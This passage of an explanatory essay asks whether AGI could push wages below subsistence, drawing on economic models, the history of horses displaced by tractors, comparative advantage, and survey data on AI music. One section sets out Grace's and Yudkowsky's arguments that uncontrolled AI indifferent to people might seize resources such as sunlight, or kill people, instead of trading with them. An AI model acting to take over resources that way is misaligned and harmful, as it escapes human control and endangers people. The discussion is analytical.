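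Korinek and Suh get a similar result in a version of their model where a fixed resource earns 10% of income. Wages peak after about ten years, whereas without that resource, a long tail of tasks that only people can do lets them rise forever. The fixed resource reduces the return on new machines, so investment eventually fails to keep up with automation. Baumol's effect therefore doesn't protect wages permanently in this version, even though some human-only work always remains.

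Barnett expects that technological progress will eventually stop offsetting the downward pressure that additional AGIs put on wages, because innovation has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, further growth in the number of AGIs pushes wages down.

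When wages fall in an economy of humans, starvation eventually stops the fall by reducing the supply of workers. With AGI, wages can keep falling until they reach the cost of running an AGI, which Barnett argues could be well below the cost of feeding a human. A human body uses about 100 watts. An AGI that did a person's job on the same power would use about one cent's worth of electricity an hour, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

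Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He reached these figures by judgment rather than from a formula, and he allowed for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer a human, both of which his equation leaves out.

### Living without wages

Barnett is nonetheless fairly optimistic about how people would live. Dividends, government payments and charity could support them comfortably, provided that nobody expropriates them.

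The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world whose workers are "ems", software copies of individual human brains. Anyone can copy a skilled em as cheaply as any other program, so competition pushes ems' wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware, power and space they need to run. Humans can't live on that and mostly stop working. Many do well anyway, because they own much of the capital in an economy that doubles every month or so, and even modest savings grow enormously.

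In Hanson's scenario, humans stay rich only if they owned assets when the ems arrived. Similarly, in Barnett's equation, the thousandfold expansion that halves wages makes landlords 500 times richer. People would be left without an income if they had only their labor to sell and no family, charity or government willing to support them. Many would be young adults who had not had time to save, and others would live in poor countries with few data centers to tax.

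## Evidence from horses, ants and buyers who prefer a human

Horses went through something like the collapse that Barnett fears for people. The economist Wassily Leontief, who made the comparison famous, predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that humans would lose their central role in production just as horses had lost theirs in farming, where tractors eventually replaced them all.

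*Learning (more) from horse employment history* traces the analogy between horses and human workers back to 1966 and reports that most economists now scoff at it. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, as Leontief might have expected, but it has generally stayed far below that since. But horses also benefited from new technology for a long time before they did badly out of it.

### How horses lost their jobs

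A horse can pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road. When England began building canals on a large scale, around 1750, some observers expected the country to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport led people to ship many more goods, and overall demand for horses held steady or grew.

Railways replaced horse-drawn coaches but also created work for horses. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one was left by 1833. But the trains needed horses to take passengers and freight to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

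An optimist could once have cited 150 years of evidence that machines make more work for horses. Economists often argue that machines create new jobs by making goods cheaper, which leaves consumers with money to spend on other things. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that this argument applies equally to horses.

The internal combustion engine then reduced the demand for horses. *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (Greenspun, 2008) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who counts 3.25 million working horses in England in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark adds that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed."

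In the United States, the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*. The American horse population was about 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960. Olmstead and Rhode also estimate how much pulling power farms got from animals and from tractors:

| Year | Animals (million horsepower) | Tractors (million horsepower) | Tractors' share |
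|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% |

Tractors took over one task at a time. Early models were good at plowing, but tractors couldn't weed between rows of growing crops until a new design came out in 1924. Rubber tires, introduced in 1932, made them much better at hauling. The work horses still had in 1940 was a poor guide to what they would keep. More than half of American farms then had horses or mules and no tractor, but within a few years most farms didn't need the animals at all.

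Breeders anticipated the decline of working horses much earlier. The real price of a grown horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925, and by 1931 breeders were raising only about half the foals needed to maintain the population. From the mid-1920s, horses usually made up only 15% to 30% of farmers' investment in new pulling power, even though they still supplied most of the pulling power in use. If human work followed the same pattern, people might stop paying to train for a job long before the job disappeared.

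Productivity statistics would not have helped anyone foresee that horses would be replaced. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, observes that if the harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls, output per horse goes up. Horses' measured productivity therefore rose every year until hardly any horses were left.

### Why comparative advantage didn't save them

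*Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains this with an example. Suppose that in a day a horse can plow one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in plowing.

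A farmer who owns a horse and a tractor and has three acres to plow each day should give one acre to the horse and two to the tractor. The tractor then has three-fifths of the day left, enough to haul 30 ton-miles. Without the horse, the tractor would have to plow all three acres and could haul only 20 ton-miles. The horse is therefore worth 10 ton-miles a day.

If hauling pays 30 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in $3 a day. That is a good deal if it costs $2 a day to keep. But if competition from other tractors and trucks pushes the price of hauling down to 10 cents, the horse brings in only $1. Its comparative advantage is exactly what it was before, and the farmer would still be better off without it. (This is Restrepo's wage formula with a tractor in place of the computer. The horse can earn no more than the value of the tractor time it saves.)

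Horses' living costs also fell, as one might expect given that tractors made farming more efficient. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Olmstead and Rhode find that cheaper feed and cheaper horses slowed the spread of tractors, especially in the South, but only for a while.

Besides feed, horses needed shelter, vets and a lot of the farmer's time. The Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours a year in looking after animals. In its comments section, *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggests that these other costs probably didn't fall enough to keep horses in work, and concedes that this weakens the analogy. AI might make nearly everything a person needs cheaper, whereas the tractor mostly made food cheaper. A low wage would then buy more, though people would still be in trouble if their pay fell faster than their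 cost of living.

The land that fed horses also had a more valuable use. In 1915, American horses and mules ate the crops grown on 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers used most of the freed land to produce food and fiber for people. In Barnett's model, humans lose the land that feeds them in the same way, because the owners of AGIs offer more for it.

### Are humans different?

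Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, thinks they are. He had argued in *AGI will not make labor worthless* that people would still have valuable work after AGI, and many readers asked in response about horses. He answered them in a second post in 2025.

Tabarrok first argues that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses because they were about a hundred times better at everything, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. An AI might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists. People could then specialize in economics, and more AI would increase what they produce. He accepts that their wages could still fall if the price of what they make drops faster than their output grows.

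The history doesn't fit this very well. Olmstead and Rhode describe horses and early tractors as "imperfect substitutes", because farmers needed horses for jobs that tractors couldn't do. In the plowing example, too, the tractor is five times better at one job and ten times better at the other. That difference gives the horse a comparative advantage, but the farmer still gets rid of the horse.

An employer can replace a worker with an imperfect substitute if it is cheaper. The AI's skill at programming would help a human economist only if programming firms bid up the price of AI until it became expensive to use for economics. That could happen if AI were scarce. But starting another copy of an AI takes minutes if there is a spare chip, while raising and training a new human worker takes about twenty years. So this part of Tabarrok's reply depends on the supply of compute.

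His second point, that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, is stronger. Food prices have plummeted, but farmers still earn a living because machines let each of them grow much more.

Horses also gained from technology, as long as it needed a horse. The canal boat made them far more productive, but the truck did not. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses a small model to show what people would need to benefit as well. In the model, goods come either from people working with equipment or from fully automated production, and investors put their money wherever it earns more. As automation improves, investors buy less equipment for people to work with, which makes people less productive.

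In the model, labor earns two-thirds of the income from human-run production, and wages avoid falling only if the technology for that production improves at least a third as fast as full automation does. If automation improves by 10% a year, human-run production has to improve by about 3.3%. If it improves by only 2%, wages fall by roughly 2% a year. The model is highly simplified, but it shows that better tools for workers may not be enough to protect wages if the tools that replace workers improve much faster.

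Tabarrok's last point is that people own the machines and can choose to spend the proceeds on each other. Horses owned nothing, so the extra money from mechanized farming went to Americans, who spent it on things that horses couldn't provide. Leontief also thought such differences mattered, writing in 1979 that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. He wanted them to vote for shorter working hours and for policies that would keep family incomes rising.

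The biggest difference between people and horses seems to be that people can own machines or vote themselves a share of the profits. This can help them even if nobody wants to hire them, but it has little to do with comparative advantage. Tabarrok describes his case as plausible rather than "a mathematical deduction".

### Would a much stronger party trade at all?

The argument so far assumes that humans own the AI and that the worst an employer can do is not hire someone. A more alarming possibility is that AI systems would act for themselves and see no reason to trade with people, much as people see no reason to trade with ants.

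Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or checking walls for leaks. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 of sugar. Grace guesses that the colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

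She argues that we can't hire ants because we can't tell them what the job is or what it pays. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AI systems won't have this problem with people, since they can already talk to us. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to get out of the way, which is worth something to a stronger party that would otherwise have to use force.

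Grace's cleaning costs are guesses, but her point about communication is good, though less reassuring about pay. Ants would be worth hiring because they can do things that people can't, and she concedes that at some point humans will have nothing comparable to offer AI. Also, if explaining a task to a person and checking the result took more of an AI's time than doing the task itself, the AI would lose by accepting the person's help even at a wage of zero.

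The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to relying on trade at all. His essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* describes AI systems that can capture all the Sun's energy. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would mean giving up about one part in two billion of that energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it.

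If humanity tried to buy the sunlight instead, Yudkowsky says, it would be like trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault would pay that only if the cookie were worth $77 to him and he couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to use the sunlight to make something the AI valued more than anything the AI could make with the same sunlight.

Ricardo's law can't settle this because, as *Comparative advantage and AI* explains, it assumes that both sides can walk away. It shows that they do at least as well by trading as by ignoring each other, but it doesn't rule out that the stronger side could do better still by killing the weaker one and taking its property. Yudkowsky's example is the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans and Native Americans did trade, but the land was often worth more to the settlers than anything its owners could sell them.

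This argument is about AI that nobody controls and that doesn't care about people. Smith assumes instead that humans own the AI and the law protects their property, in which case nobody seizes the sunlight. That assumption matters a great deal, and whether it holds depends on law and control over AI rather than on economics.

### Jobs that need a human

The remaining jobs for horses, such as racing and pony rides, mostly require an actual horse. Some human work may similarly require a human. A parent who wants a human teacher, or a fan who wants a human singer, won't accept a machine, even one that does the job equally well.

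When buyers prefer a human, people keep their jobs for a different reason than comparative advantage. The price of compute limits what Smith's human doctor can charge only if patients don't mind whether a human or an AI treats them. If a patient insists on a human, no amount of compute can produce what she wants, so that limit no longer applies, and the doctor would still have work even if compute were free.

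Music is an early test, because AI already makes songs that pass for human ones. The research firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online in eight countries in October 2025, with quotas to match each country's population, as Deezer (2025), the streaming service that commissioned the survey, explains. In a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% of people couldn't tell which was which. (Pure guesswork should have done better than 3%, so many listeners probably assumed the AI songs were human.)

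People don't seem to play much AI music, though. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but they account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that is still true, genuine listening could be less than half a percent of all streams.

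Taste does not explain all of this. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and its own playlists, so listeners rarely come across them. New uploads also compete with decades of older recordings, and many new human songs find no audience either.

The results are rather different for listeners who haven't had Deezer's filtering. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In the new survey, again of 9,000 people, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track isn't much, but it suggests that people are happy to keep AI music if nobody tells them what it is. A preference for human work may therefore support human jobs only where buyers can trust the label.

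The survey also found that 80% of people want AI music labeled and 41% of streaming users would like to filter it out, down from 45% a year earlier. Attitudes vary a lot by country. In Brazil, 61% consider AI a valuable tool for making music, compared with 37% in the United States, where the figure fell 17 points in a year. Deezer has a commercial interest in these findings because it licenses its detection software to other companies.

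None of these figures measures how much more buyers would pay for something because a human made it. Poll respondents can say they prefer human music without paying extra for it, and subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever songs they play. To measure that premium, we would need to see buyers choose between human and AI versions of the same thing at different prices.

### How many jobs, and who would pay?

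The number of horses kept for recreation gives a rough idea of how many workers this kind of demand could support. Olmstead and Rhode cite a count of 5.3 million horses and other equines in the United States in 1999, almost all of them kept for recreation. That is about a fifth of the number on farms in 1918, but more than there were in 1960, so Americans evidently wanted more horses for pleasure as they got richer.

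People might do better than that, because a very rich society could pay everyone well by spending a small share of its income on human work. In Smith's hypothetical world, where income averages $10 million a person, spending 1% of it on things only a human can provide would come to $100,000 per person. At an average income of $90,000, 1% would come to $900.

People who sell human services need some customers whose income comes from another source. A barber and a singer can buy from each other, but if machines produce their food and electricity, they also need customers who own machines or receive a share of the profits. If ownership were widespread, there would be plenty of such customers. But if 3,000 people owned nearly everything in a country of 300 million, each would have to buy enough to support about 100,000 others, and it is hard to imagine one person wanting that many haircuts, concerts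 and tutors.

The owners might also prefer to spend their money on something else. Tabarrok worries that people could end up living mostly in virtual worlds, where AI makes the status symbols that everyone wants.

The number of jobs that a preference for humans supports also depends on how many customers each worker can serve. One singer's recording can satisfy millions of fans who insist on a human, so even a strong preference for human music might support only a few musicians. Haircuts and nursing take up a worker's time for each customer, so an equally strong preference would support far more workers. But people who had lost other jobs would move into that work too, and competition among them would lower pay unless demand grew as fast as their numbers.
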